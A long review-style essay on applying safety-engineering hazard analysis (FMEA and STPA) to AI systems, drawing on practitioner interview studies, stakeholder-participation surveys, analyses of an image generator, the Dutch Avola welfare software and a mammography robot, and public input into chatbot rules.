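Participants' doubts about FMEA began with its first step, listing what each part of a system does. This works for a food-tracking app, which logs meals and informs the user, but much less well for a large model, because, as one research scientist put it, the functions are spread through the model and the boundaries between them disappear. Participants also noticed that the method leaves out the setting in which people use the software. When they came to the effects of a failure, they asked whether to count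 effects on the company, the users or society. One researcher said that for some risks nobody can tell whether the probability is 10 or 90 per cent, which would make FMEA's score for occurrence little better than a guess.

Participants liked STPA because it begins with stakeholders and what they stand to lose. A programme manager said that it made people look at a harm from both the technical and the social side. A product manager liked the control structure because it limits a search for possible problems that could otherwise be endless. Participants also liked the list of ways an instruction can go wrong.

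Practitioners weren't sure what to draw in STPA's control structure. It could show the company's own procedures for building a model or people using the product, and nobody knew where ecological harm would go in either version. An ethicist warned that the diagram replaces social life with rough proxies, so an analyst needs to know what it leaves out. STPA was also less familiar than FMEA, and people wanted evidence that it worked before they put effort into learning it. One product manager thought both methods were so far from the engineering culture at technology companies that these companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person".

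It is hard to know how much weight to give the practitioners' enthusiasm. They had just spent half an hour describing a chaotic job and might have welcomed any orderly procedure, including a plain checklist, which the interviewer didn't offer for comparison. Their objections are more informative because several are specific enough to check in a trial. The interviews ran out of time, so they provide hardly any evidence about the last step of STPA, which is explaining why an unsafe instruction might come about.

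The study's own summary of the methods shows how easily specialist terms change meaning when people borrow them. Rismani and colleagues describe hazards in STPA as "sources of harm", which is close to the broad definition that Leveson rejected. They also describe FMEA's detection score as running from least to most likely to be detected, the opposite of the standard sheet. If careful researchers can reverse the scale, a project team with only a week for the work could easily do the same.

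The interviews took place a few months before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The participants had already assessed large language models, and they asked how either method would work for a system with no defined use or very many uses. That question has since become more pressing. The participants' impressions of what companies are willing to pay for may be out of date.

### Colleagues who translate

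For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), an earlier and smaller study, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic interviewed eight people for half an hour each. They had approached 37, mostly through personal connections, and suspected that the topic put people off because discussing known risks can create liability. Two of the eight asked to see the questions in advance.

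Only one of the eight interviewees mentioned a formal, tracked process of hazard analysis at their company. Another had invented a method that the company liked but found too complicated for its schedule. Teams recorded hazards in spreadsheets, and one company knew of specialist software but wouldn't pay for it. In the position paper *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong (2025) writes that FMEA and STPA are still rarely adopted for machine learning products because they take time and rely on experienced experts.

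Without an established method, much of the work falls to individuals who explain one group of colleagues to another. For *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023), Deng, Yildirim and colleagues interviewed or held workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies, all of whom had worked on fairness. Participants described data scientists who judged a model by its outputs, and designers and product managers who judged it by customer complaints.

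A data scientist at a healthcare company worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained fairness measures through situations from the company's own service. A designer ran joint evaluation sessions and sketched the links between everyone's measures as they talked. According to the designer, people "started to use similar terminologies" and began to collaborate once they understood one another's goals. A product manager used an FMEA in team meetings to examine a model's false positives and false negatives, so at least one team has used the method as a common language for fairness. The only evidence that these sessions worked comes from the people who ran them.

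Some of these translations lost much of the original meaning. The same product manager rated explainability and fairness on a scale of 1 to 10, because engineers "just don't like low scores". Others admitted that they used numbers as a trick to get engineers' attention, and that the numbers missed much of what they meant by fairness. This resembles Galison's trading language, except that the engineers supplied nearly all the vocabulary.

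The translators did much of this work unpaid or unnoticed. A machine learning engineer at a small company wrote an introduction to fairness in her spare time, which the company then gave to all new employees. She sometimes had to revise it several times a week to keep up with research. As a woman of colour, she felt uncomfortable lecturing colleagues about why fairness should come first. When a designer arranged another fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already got the answer at the last one.

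*It is currently hodgepodge* (Varanasi and Goyal, 2023) draws on interviews with 23 practitioners at 10 organisations between April and June 2022. One programme manager called people who take on responsible AI work unasked "responsible innovation vigilantes". Two participants had given up this work because they couldn't combine it with their jobs.

In some of these cases, people understood one another and still disagreed. A senior data scientist said that about half of the team thought the organisation could adopt one set of values for all its products, and the other half vehemently opposed the idea. Another team was building a model to manage street lighting for a client in the energy sector. The team wanted to prioritise high-crime areas, where a blackout would be dangerous. The client replied that vandals there would only break the lights again and create a backlog of repairs. Both sides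 knew what "safety" meant, but the client preferred efficiency, and the team let the matter drop.

### Whom companies consult

Some practitioners also involved people outside their companies. A data scientist at a start-up invited charities and government officials to a panel on what explainability meant to them, and an engineer took colleagues to visit the communities in India they were building a healthcare model for. Many of the people Rismani and colleagues interviewed wanted to do more of this. One ethicist worried about judging the whole world through "an American lens". But a product manager pointed out that it takes time and money to find the right people, explain the project to them and then get their help.

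Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared this practice with official advice. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 governmental, international and civil society organisations. Of these organisations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance decision-making power, and 22 recommended it to anticipate risks better. They then surveyed 130 people who said they worked on AI, asking most questions about one particular system, and interviewed ten of them.

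Practitioners gave mainly commercial reasons for involving stakeholders. Some 58 per cent did so to understand stakeholders' needs, 48 per cent to make the product easier to use, and only 11 per cent to give some control to the people the system affects.

| Group outside the company | Respondents who said their system affects this group | Respondents who involved this group |
|---|---|---|
| People affected who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |
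| The general public | 28% | 4% |

Kallina and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to involve a group they expected to affect, and found no significant difference. But 11 per cent of 130 is about 14 people, and a test on so few can easily miss a real difference. The gap between the columns doesn't depend on this test.

The timing of consultation matters as much as the number of people consulted. Companies mostly consulted outsiders after settling the system's purpose, by showing them a prototype or testing how easily they could use it. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objective with its users or other affected people. The welfare city would be doing the same if it decided to refuse marked claims and only then asked claimants whether the refusal letter was readable.

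One interviewee found serious risks to a vulnerable group and reported them to management. The managers cared only about reputation: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit". Better terms would have made little difference, because the interviewee had identified the hazard and the managers had understood the report.

The survey relied on respondents' accounts of their own work, and it recruited them with the word "stakeholder", which probably attracted people who were keen on involvement. Most respondents were men in the United Kingdom. People tend to report more consultation than they do, so actual practice may well be worse than reported.

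"Stakeholder involvement" has itself become a misleading shared term. Software companies have used it for decades to mean finding out what customers want, whereas the guidance uses it to mean giving affected people some power. A company could therefore say truthfully that it involves stakeholders after watching six caseworkers try out a screen. Kallina and colleagues propose four narrower terms:

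- Participatory development, in which affected people help to develop the system, including people who don't use it and communities at particular risk.
- Public participation, in which civil society groups contribute to development or to regulation.
- Expert involvement, which means consulting specialists who don't represent affected communities.
- Public oversight mechanisms, such as public audits.

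Under the new terms, involving the six caseworkers or a lawyer who specialises in welfare would not count as participatory development. The terms wouldn't oblige anybody to invite a claimant, but an ombudsman or a journalist could ask a company which of the four it had done.

### Which obstacles are about words

Practitioners tend to describe their difficulties all at once, and a shared language would help with some much more than with others.

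| Obstacle | An example from the interviews | What a shared language could do |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Colleagues of a designer interviewed by Deng and colleagues talked about fairness without agreeing what it meant for their users, and got nowhere | Remove much of the problem, if it covers the particular product |
| Incentive | A researcher told Rismani and colleagues that product teams set risk work aside when it doesn't count towards their performance | Very little, unless managers also measure teams on it |
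| Time | A research manager told Rismani and colleagues about having a month to build the data for testing a product against misuse | Save some explaining later, after costing time to learn |
| Authority | An ethics analyst told Rismani and colleagues that those who assess a system may have no power to act on what they find | Make a refusal to act easier to see and record |

Some obstacles to discussing hazards together come from status rather than vocabulary. One person interviewed by Martelaro and colleagues said that a designer on the team was usually left out of these discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". A systems engineer complained that other engineers kept details from the safety team, which they considered not technical enough. Learning the terms in the *STPA Handbook* might make it harder to justify leaving the designer out, but it would not guarantee him an invitation.

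More precise language could worsen one obstacle, the fear of liability. Martelaro and colleagues heard that organisations had avoided looking for hazards so that nobody could blame them later. A programme manager in the other study described teams deciding for themselves what was fair enough and worrying about who would be liable if they were wrong. An entry stating that the program marks 1,000 honest claimants a year, with a name and a date beside it, is far more useful for safety than a note that "some users may be affected", but it is also much stronger evidence in a lawsuit. A company that expects to be sued may therefore prefer the vague note, even if a common vocabulary is available.

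Privacy is the best example of a term that works across professions in these companies. Of the 23 people whom Varanasi and Goyal interviewed, 18 were comfortable talking about values such as privacy and security but much less familiar with explainability and robustness. One participant in the study by Deng and colleagues had repeatedly failed to get their company to adopt a fairness checklist. A colleague then suggested adding its questions to the privacy assessment that every team already had to complete before launch. This worked, and people from other teams began asking how they could help with fairness.

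Privacy probably has this advantage because companies have compliance departments and compulsory forms for it. If so, companies had the authority to enforce privacy before their staff shared a vocabulary for it, and people learned the vocabulary because they needed it to launch products. Participants who used the privacy process in this way all worked at companies with at least 25,000 employees, so a small firm might have no such process to borrow. Similarly, Kallina and colleagues found that only 28 per cent of their respondents involved stakeholders to meet legal requirements, but those who did ranked it second among their reasons.

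More recent evidence comes mainly from researchers. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* reports consultations in 2026 with 42 AI risk and safety professionals in nine sectors. They were asked, among other things, how useful they would find the framework's methods, and people tend to answer such questions politely. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them academics, and interviewed 17 about why the field does so little research with human participants.

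The respondents rated how much each obstacle had affected them, from 0 to 4. Lack of time had the highest average, 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3. Uncertainty about methods, the closest item to a problem of language, averaged 1.6. Technical researchers rated it higher (1.9) than those who study AI in its social setting (0.9), and they also collaborated least with other disciplines. One technical researcher suggested that describing studies of people in different terms might make them more appealing to AI safety researchers.

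One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than a thousand dollars. Another had a complete proposal for a study of how people interact with AI, estimated at 300,000 dollars, but had to abandon it after losing a grant.

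## Trials of hazard analysis on AI systems

One researcher can do a hazard analysis at a desk in a few days, so trying one out takes much less work than running a study with hundreds of participants. Several teams have now tried one on an AI system. Their trials should interest the practitioners who said in interviews that they wanted evidence for STPA before learning it. The trials give a fair idea of what the methods find, but none of the teams measured whether the analysis made any system safer.

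### Six analyses of an image generator

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both STPA and FMEA to text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions. They looked at three stages: engineers preparing the training data, a company combining the model with filters that block adult content, and a filmmaker using the result to sketch scenes for a client. Eight people who build or evaluate such models explained their work in interviews, and 15 artists described theirs in workshops. One researcher then did all six analyses, each of which took 10 to 12 hours, and three colleagues commented on them.

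| Stage | Failures found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with its filters | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

An unsafe control action is an instruction or decision that leads to a hazard. The equal totals for the two methods mean very little, because the researchers described several of these lists as non-exhaustive and the totals partly reflect when they stopped adding items.

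For the FMEA, the researcher went through the six filters that turn raw data into a training set and asked how each could remove too little, too much or the wrong thing. The filter that removes non-English text might also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups, or words that only some social groups use. The model would then fail to recognise some of the words that artists from those groups use. Rismani and colleagues hadn't seen anyone discuss this problem.

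The STPA found the same problem in different words, along with some that the FMEA didn't include. The staff who decide what the training data must not contain might send their requirements to the product team too late to build the filters. At the second stage, the product team never saw the results from the filters that the other team had designed. An analyst listing the ways a filter can fail has no obvious place to record that the requirements for it arrived late.

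Rismani and colleagues don't name anything that only the FMEA found, but the FMEA was more detailed. It has a separate entry for every filter, even the one that discards captions made up mostly of numbers, whereas the STPA diagram shows all the data filters as a single box. The STPA would probably be more useful to a manager, and the FMEA to the engineer who maintains the filters.

This is weak evidence about which method is better. One person did both analyses of each stage, so ideas from one could easily have influenced the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They checked their findings against published work, but this can't settle whether a new finding is an insight or a mistake, and they admit that predictions of things that haven't happened are hard to validate.

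The list of losses has a gap that matters more for affected people. It covers creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. Rismani and colleagues mention in their background section that artists object to companies training models on their work and worry about their livelihoods, but neither concern is on the list. They had invited only artists who already used these models, and their analysis of the training data began after the data had been collected. None of the six analyses covers an illustrator whose drawings are in the data and who has lost commissions to the software.

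### Adapting STPA to machine learning

The image generator trial used both methods unmodified. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) asked whether STPA has to change for AI systems. Their three cases were a model under development in the Netherlands that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human in between, and the same image generator with the same six losses. They produced a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

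Most of STPA carried over to the AI systems, but the control structure needed more care. The sepsis model's warnings are only advice as long as doctors are free to ignore them. If the hospital requires doctors to act on the warnings, the model in effect controls the doctors, and the diagram should show it above them. Likewise, the program in the invented welfare office only marks claims, but the instruction to refuse marked claims gives it control over the caseworker.

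Analysts following the guideline also consider what happens when a model changes. A company may retrain it, update it or let more people use it, and the safeguards may not keep up. Rismani and colleagues argue that traditional STPA rarely covers this, because engineers usually apply it to systems whose abilities stay the same.

They dealt with the problem of models with no fixed use by drawing the boundary around the making and publishing of one storyboard, because "use of the demo" was too vague for an analyst to say which hazards anybody could control. Within that boundary, somebody can change the artist's prompts, the filters and the decision to publish. A company whose model has many uses would need many analyses, or would have to choose a few and hope they were the important ones.

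The sepsis case is the clearest example of a problem that a test of the model would miss. Even if an audit found the model's accuracy acceptable, a doctor who didn't understand why the alarm had gone off might order the wrong test, and the baby could die. An analyst can work back through the control structure to ask whether the trouble started with the data, the model's training or the doctor's understanding of the model, each of which a different person would have to fix. This is roughly what Dobbe hoped a shared language would do. The analysis was still hypothetical, though, because nobody had used it to investigate an actual misdiagnosis.

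The amount of information behind the cases varied a lot. For the insulin program, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months. For the sepsis model, she met the developer and a data scientist once and otherwise relied mainly on a published article. The losses identified in the sepsis case were the death or injury of a baby, wasted time, damage to the doctor's reputation and a breach of privacy. A parent might have added the distress of a false alarm to this list.

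Rismani and colleagues accept that an analysis depends on the analyst's values. They suggest that several people with different backgrounds could do the analysis separately and compare their lists, which would be a good test of how much the method contributes. In their own study, one researcher did the analyses and others reviewed them. They also tried the guideline on students in a graduate ethics course and in workshops, but they used the feedback to improve the text rather than to find out whether the students spotted more hazards with it.

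PHASE aimed partly to make STPA's terms easier for people who build machine learning products. It does this mainly with examples, and it keeps nearly all of the original terms, including "process model" and "unsafe control action". Its running example is COMPAS, a score courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The four losses in the example are justice, privacy, the company's reputation and the judge's credibility, and the last two do not fall on the defendants being scored.

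### Bringing outsiders into the analysis of Avola

Much of the work on public services comes from Delft. *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (Delfos, Zuiderwijk, Dobbe and colleagues, 2024) gives an empirical account of system safety in government. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), De Troya, Enbergs, Dobbe and colleagues went further and asked outsiders to help with an STPA.

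The researchers studied Avola, which caseworkers in a Dutch city use to assess whether people are eligible for welfare benefits. It applies rules that translate welfare law into software, and legal experts have checked the translation. Unlike the systems in the earlier trials, it doesn't learn from data. The city lists Avola as high-risk in its algorithm register, a public catalogue of the 18 algorithmic systems it uses. The researchers wanted to know what people could learn from the register and what it left out.

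Eight people took part. Four worked for the city, three on algorithm governance and one as the manager of Avola. Two worked for the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the city. The other two were a legal adviser at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and a policy adviser at the Open State Foundation, both civil society organisations.

The researchers interviewed the city's staff and held a separate brainstorming session with the outsiders. They then ran two three-hour mapping workshops, one for two of the city's staff and one for the four outsiders. Each workshop opened with a 20-minute example of an STPA for another welfare system. Participants received a large printed map of Avola and the people and rules around it, which the researchers had drafted mainly from the register. They also received a worksheet with eleven questions, such as what was missing from the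 map and where they would place themselves on it. They worked alone for 40 minutes and then compared notes. The six annotated maps were merged into one, with colours showing who had added what.

The city's staff added the political hierarchy, which the register didn't explain. They said the aldermen commission both Avola and the register, receive the results of the risk assessments and decide whether to approve a system. The aldermen report to the city council, and the ministry and the national parliament are above them. An organisation that wants to change the register would need to know this.

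Staff from the civil society organisations concentrated on ways to complain and the quality of the safeguards. The register included the city's complaints procedure, and the staff added the data protection authority, the AI Act, the civil courts and the ombudsman. They thought few citizens would manage a freedom of information request and that journalists and organisations like their own were more likely to use one. They also asked who had taken part in the risk assessments, whether the assessments covered the current version of the software, and who held the company behind Avola to account.

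The two ombudsman staff added the least to the map, mainly counsellors and support organisations a citizen could turn to. They were more interested in what happens to the citizen than in how the system works. One said their work is about people and called the map "a completely different way of thinking". The other pointed out that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on it.

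Counting additions to a diagram underrates the contribution of people who know about cases. The scenario that the researchers worked out most fully starts with a problem raised by one of the ombudsman's staff, an out-of-date record. De Troya and colleagues accept the criticism and conclude that such maps are unlikely to address affected citizens' concerns, because they can't convey the human story.

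### From an old record to a refused benefit

In a hypothetical scenario, a citizen's details are out of date, perhaps because she hasn't updated them or because a server has failed. Avola checks her claim against the old record and wrongly recommends refusing it. According to the register, this shouldn't matter much, because the caseworker makes the final decision.

The researchers then ask what might stop the caseworker from noticing the error. She may believe Avola simply applies the law and so can't be biased or wrong. She may be short of time. If she disagrees with its recommendation, she may have to write a justification, which quality assurance staff will check. So she approves the recommendation, and an eligible person loses benefits.

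In the researchers' table, the loss is the denial of benefits, the hazard is "opaque decision logic", the more specific hazard is the caseworker's overreliance on Avola, and the unsafe control action is her approval of a wrong recommendation.

In a second scenario, the woman complains and the city sends her complaint back to the caseworker responsible for her case. If caseworkers treat every complaint as a single case, nobody may notice that the same error keeps recurring or ask the company to correct the software. The city had assessed Avola's effect on fundamental rights. The assessment form asked how often the system made mistakes, and the answer given was "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The register's public entry for the assessment recorded only that the city had done one, so an ombudsman or a court would have little information to work from.

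These scenarios are more useful to a city than another warning about bias because the city can act on them, for example by counting the refusals that caseworkers later reverse and reporting the total to someone who can change the software.

### How much the participants contributed

De Troya and colleagues say that participants' contributions allowed them to find hazards they couldn't have seen from the register alone. That is probably true, but the register alone is a weak baseline, because the researchers had much more to work with.

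| Part of the scenarios | Where the researchers got it |
|---|---|
| A record may be out of date | Ombudsman staff, on the map |
| The register can't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide | A civil society participant |
| People may rely too much on software | Published research |
| A complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible | An interview with municipal staff |
| The city doesn't track Avola's errors | The city's own rights assessment |

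The researchers could have found the last three without any mapping workshop. A fairer comparison would have given a second team the same interviews and documents but no workshops, to see which hazards it missed. Only six people worked on the maps, so the study also can't show whether another ombudsman's office would have raised the same points.

Because STPA is complex, the researchers asked the participants to help with only one of its four steps, the map. The researchers chose the losses, looked for unsafe control actions and wrote the scenarios themselves. It seems reasonable to leave the technical steps to people who know the method, but choosing the losses needs no training, and it determines what the rest of the analysis looks for. The researchers' table lists denial of benefits, deterioration of the system's performance and inability to contest a decision. It leaves out cases in which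 Avola wrongly recommends approval and the city later demands the money back, a loss that someone who had been through it might have put first.

No claimants or caseworkers took part. The study focused on the register, and the researchers chose participants who knew how cities govern algorithms and how this affects citizens. They argue that organisations acting for citizens can connect experience of harm with the expertise needed to seek redress. That is a sensible reason to invite an ombudsman but a weaker one for leaving out caseworkers, whom the researchers could presumably have reached through the city. Caseworkers' trust in Avola is central to the main scenario, but whether they trust it too much remains a guess.

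The two groups also never discussed the map with each other. Civil society staff asked who had been involved in the rights assessment, and a municipal employee in the other workshop could probably have answered quickly. The researchers carried information between the groups and merged the maps afterwards. Participants did not have to agree, since every addition could go on the map in its own colour. In this respect, the map was more like one of Star and Griesemer's boundary objects than a common language, and only the four researchers had to understand everyone's terms.

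They report that neither Avola nor the register changed as a result. The city did give them access to its documents, which other cities might not have done, and the outsiders' questions could easily serve as a list of what a better register should include.

### Whether opaque logic is a hazard

Leveson defines a hazard as something that needs only bad outside conditions to become a loss. If two aeroplanes are flying too close together, a gust of wind could be enough. Opaque logic at the benefits office leads to a refusal only if Avola also makes a mistake and the caseworker lets it through, and both happen inside the system. De Troya and colleagues treat an error in the model as an outside condition, which is hard to reconcile with a diagram that has Avola in the middle. The out-of-date record is a better candidate for an outside condition, at least when it is out of date because the citizen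 hasn't updated it.

Opacity is therefore better described as a cause. The hazard is that Avola has recommended refusing an eligible person and nobody who could overrule it knows of the mistake. The two descriptions lead to different fixes. If opacity is the hazard, the safety rule would be that Avola must show its reasoning, and the city might add a screen listing the legal articles behind each recommendation. A caseworker could read that screen and still approve the refusal, because the reasoning would be correct and the error would be in the claimant's record. If the hazard is the unnoticed mistake, the city would have to consider who checks the record, how much time caseworkers have and whether anybody speaks to the claimant.

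The label works better for another loss in the same table, the inability to contest a decision. A claimant who can't find out why the city refused her may have no way to challenge the refusal, even if everyone in the office does their job. Because Avola consists of written rules, the city could remove this opacity by publishing them. The developers of a large neural network don't have that option.

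Other teams also mix hazards with their causes. The PHASE guideline gives Leveson's definition of a hazard nearly word for word, but its list of hazards for COMPAS includes a judge who misunderstands the prediction and developers who don't know how the model makes it. In STPA, a person's lack of understanding would normally be a reason for an unsafe decision rather than a hazard. Hong's analysis of an app for hikers lists the lack of a central dashboard as a hazard, but that is a missing safeguard.

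So researchers who have studied the method closely, including Dobbe in two cases, don't consistently use its central term, "hazard", as Leveson does. Their analyses are still useful, because the late email and the uncounted errors are worth fixing whatever one calls them. But the inconsistency weakens the hope that claimants, caseworkers and engineers could all learn to mean the same thing by the word. The vocabulary is spreading anyway. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the ways people could lose control of AI systems.

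### A thousand hazards for two dollars

A language model can save much of the time hazard analysis takes. Hong used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to work through an STPA of an app that recommends outdoor trails. The model listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Finding the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model then merged similar hazards into 50, with a person deciding how finely to divide them, and suggested 10 to 15 safeguards for each.

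The app was only an illustration in a position paper, and nobody had compared the result with a human team's. Still, Hong found hazards that the researchers say they wouldn't have thought of, such as the app recommending trails in dangerous conditions or through ecologically sensitive areas.

The bottleneck is then choosing which hazards to address. Fifty is still at least five times as many as Leveson and Thomas recommend, and the PHASE guideline allows no more than ten losses, so someone has to reduce 145 losses to a list that a team can act on. Hong developed safeguards for three of the 50 hazards: poor personalisation, the missing dashboard and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent. The hazard of the trail in dangerous conditions, which could kill somebody, was not among them. Any three hazards are enough for an illustration, but a company with a launch date could make the same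 choice for worse reasons.

Language models also make it easy to list people as stakeholders without consulting them. In the hiking example, local businesses appear as a stakeholder that values community engagement, but a café owner at the start of a trail might be more concerned about parking. For the invented welfare office, a model would probably suggest that claimants value fairness and transparency, and the office could file the list as evidence that it had considered them. The same list might help if the office prepared it before a meeting with claimants, because correcting a draft is easier than starting with an empty page.

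*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents free software in which language models complete parts of an analysis. The researchers tested it on analyses that engineers and researchers had already done and report high accuracy. The software is useful to a team that wants routine entries done quickly, but it is less helpful for finding what the original analysts missed, because a program that agrees with them will repeat their omissions, such as leaving the claimant off their list.

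### A robot that the patient can stop

One recent trial shows how designers can plan for an affected person's place in the control structure. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes MammoBot, a prototype at the University of York with two robotic arms that support a patient during a breast X-ray. Patients have to hold difficult positions, and staff can't support them because of the radiation. The researchers report that, for this reason, tens of thousands of eligible women in the UK, including many wheelchair users, face substantial barriers to screening.

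Clinicians, roboticists and patient representatives worked out the procedure together before the analysis began. The researchers then combined STPA with SHARD, an older technique that uses a short list of prompts. Analysts ask what would happen if the robot failed to act when it should, acted without being asked, acted too early or too late, or used the wrong value, such as too much force.

Many of the hazards came from bad timing, people acting too soon or people misunderstanding what the robot was doing, rather than from broken parts. For example, a patient might put her weight on an arm that she thinks has stopped moving. The team turned such hazards into requirements that make safety depend less on people getting the timing right. The robot can't move, and the X-ray can't start, until the system has confirmed the patient's posture and its own readiness and the radiographer has approved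 the step.

The patient or the radiographer can also halt the arms by saying "stop", which requires no technical vocabulary. In STPA's terms, the patient gives a command that the machine has to carry out, whereas the residents in the police diagram could only give feedback.

The robot was an easier case than welfare because everyone agrees that dropping a patient is a loss, and the person at risk is in the room with the machine. The analysis still consists of predictions, since the team has tested the prototype only with a weighted mannequin and one of its own researchers. The patient controls only the movement of the arms, and a hospital could install the robot without asking any patient whether she wanted it. A person whose claim goes through Avola has even less control, because she can complain only after the decision, and her complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for it.

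## Workshops, surveys and deliberation with affected people

A patient who can stop a robot by speaking has control over it, at least while it is moving. Most people who take part in AI projects have much less control. A researcher or company asks what they think and then decides alone what to do with the answers.

### A scale for how much say people have

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on the subject, published the best-known scale of citizen participation in 1969. Her ladder has eight rungs. At the bottom, officials manipulate people while appearing to involve them. Consultation is one of the middle rungs, which she called tokenism because officials can listen and still change nothing. At the top, citizens are in control.

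*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) presents a shorter scale with four modes of participation, drawing on Arnstein and on nine traditions of participation that range from user-centred design to participatory democracy.

| Mode | What participants do | An example at the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State their preferences or rank options | Claimants rate three versions of the refusal letter |
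| Include | Discuss options that somebody else has set | Claimants debate which of three checks a caseworker should make before refusing |
| Collaborate | Help to create the options | Claimants and caseworkers write the checks together |
| Own | Decide how the process runs and what comes out of it | A claimants' union decides whether the office uses the program at all |

On this scale, the Avola workshops count as inclusion because participants annotated a map that the researchers had drafted. The patient representatives took part as collaborators, since they helped to work out MammoBot's procedure.

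Delgado and colleagues then applied the scale to 80 research papers whose authors reported using participatory methods to design an AI system. Most projects only consulted participants. All 80 let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model, for example by discussing which data it should use or what it should optimise. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. Of the 68 projects that collected preferences through interviews, surveys and similar methods, 57 met their participants only once.

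Participants could not reject AI as a solution in any of the 80 papers. This is partly due to how the researchers chose the papers, since there would probably have been no design to publish if a community had turned a system down.

They also interviewed 12 people who had worked on these projects, and heard that deadlines, funding and managers' targets had forced them to scale back their plans. One interviewee, who worked on social welfare, pointed out that the children in such cases are stakeholders too but "don't have any agency", because the law doesn't let them make decisions.

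### Focus groups on what a chatbot should say

Developers usually write the rules for their chatbots themselves, drawing on experts and documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, examined what rules would come from people whom developers rarely ask. Between December 2022 and March 2023, the researchers held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans, two each for women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. An outside firm recruited the participants, who received 150 dollars each for two hours.

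Experts on abuse aimed at each group listed the typical themes of that abuse. The researchers had a language model write conversations on those themes and picked six to ten borderline examples for each session. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's answers were, discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator, and rated them again. Two of the researchers then turned the comments into 38 rules. For instance, when one participant said that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", the two researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user.

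Finally, the researchers sorted these rules by theme and did the same with the published rules for three other chatbots: Anthropic's Claude, Google DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. A rule could count under more than one theme.

| Theme | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | Focus groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harming or threatening anyone | 30% | 38% | 73% | 11% |
| Be impartial | 0% | 4% | 0% | 21% |
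| Be helpful | 5% | 17% | 7% | 19% |
| Be humble, and don't make assumptions about the user | 5% | 4% | 0% | 13% |
| Respect human rights | 11% | 0% | 13% | 0% |

The focus groups' list overlaps with Claude's rules, but the groups cared far more about impartiality. Participants also wanted the chatbot to cite its sources and admit uncertainty. Existential risk appeared only in Claude's rules.

These differences are partly due to the method. The researchers spared participants the most toxic conversations, which are the most likely to prompt a rule against harm. They chose the examples to illustrate offensive speech, so nobody had much reason to bring up privacy or the long-term dangers of AI. A group that had discussed a chatbot giving away somebody's address would probably have asked for privacy.

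This was inclusion on Delgado's scale. Participants discussed examples that others had selected, and experts checked that the rules were faithful to what participants had said. The exercise therefore fell short of vernacularisation, but it came closer than the work on harms in education because community members supplied the material. Bergman and colleagues concede that their process was neither fully deliberative nor fully participatory, and they left it to later research to test whether rules like these reduce harm.

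### From a complaint to a constraint

In one of the invented conversations, a user from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks whether they could get a scholarship for a doctorate at Berkeley. The chatbot says that they would probably be eligible. When the user mentions five years of work as a software engineer, the chatbot replies that they no longer count as underprivileged and so are not eligible. A participant objected that this could put someone off higher education. A system safety analysis would restate the complaint as follows.

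| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| The participant's complaint | "You just don't want to discourage someone right off the bat" |
| Loss | Somebody who is entitled to a scholarship doesn't apply for it |
| Hazard | The chatbot has told a user that they are not eligible, and nobody who knows the scholarship's rules has checked |
| Constraint | The chatbot must not rule on eligibility, and must refer the user to the office that does |

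The constraint is useful because a tester can try it on a hundred scholarships and a manager can make somebody responsible for it. A participant in the same focus groups had already suggested nearly the same thing in ordinary words, saying that the chatbot should admit it couldn't decide and send the user somewhere better able to help.

But the constraint covers only wrong answers, while the participant was worried about discouragement. If the scholarship really does exclude experienced engineers, the applicant is not entitled to it and so has lost nothing. A curt reply with just a link would satisfy the constraint but might discourage people just as much. The new wording also leaves out the remark about no longer being underprivileged, a remark that somebody from a poor village might well find insulting. And "a user" could be anybody, whereas the participants were thinking about people from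 minorities, for whom bad advice can do more damage.

An analyst could add "an applicant gives up because of how the chatbot spoke to them" to the list of losses, though this would be hard to test. Keeping the original comment next to the constraint, as in the city's hazard log, is easier. Bergman and colleagues kept the participants' reasons and showed them to the experts who reviewed the rules.

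### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which the developer writes a list of principles and a language model uses them to judge which of two answers is better. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had the public write the list. Anthropic ran the project jointly with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public participation in technology.

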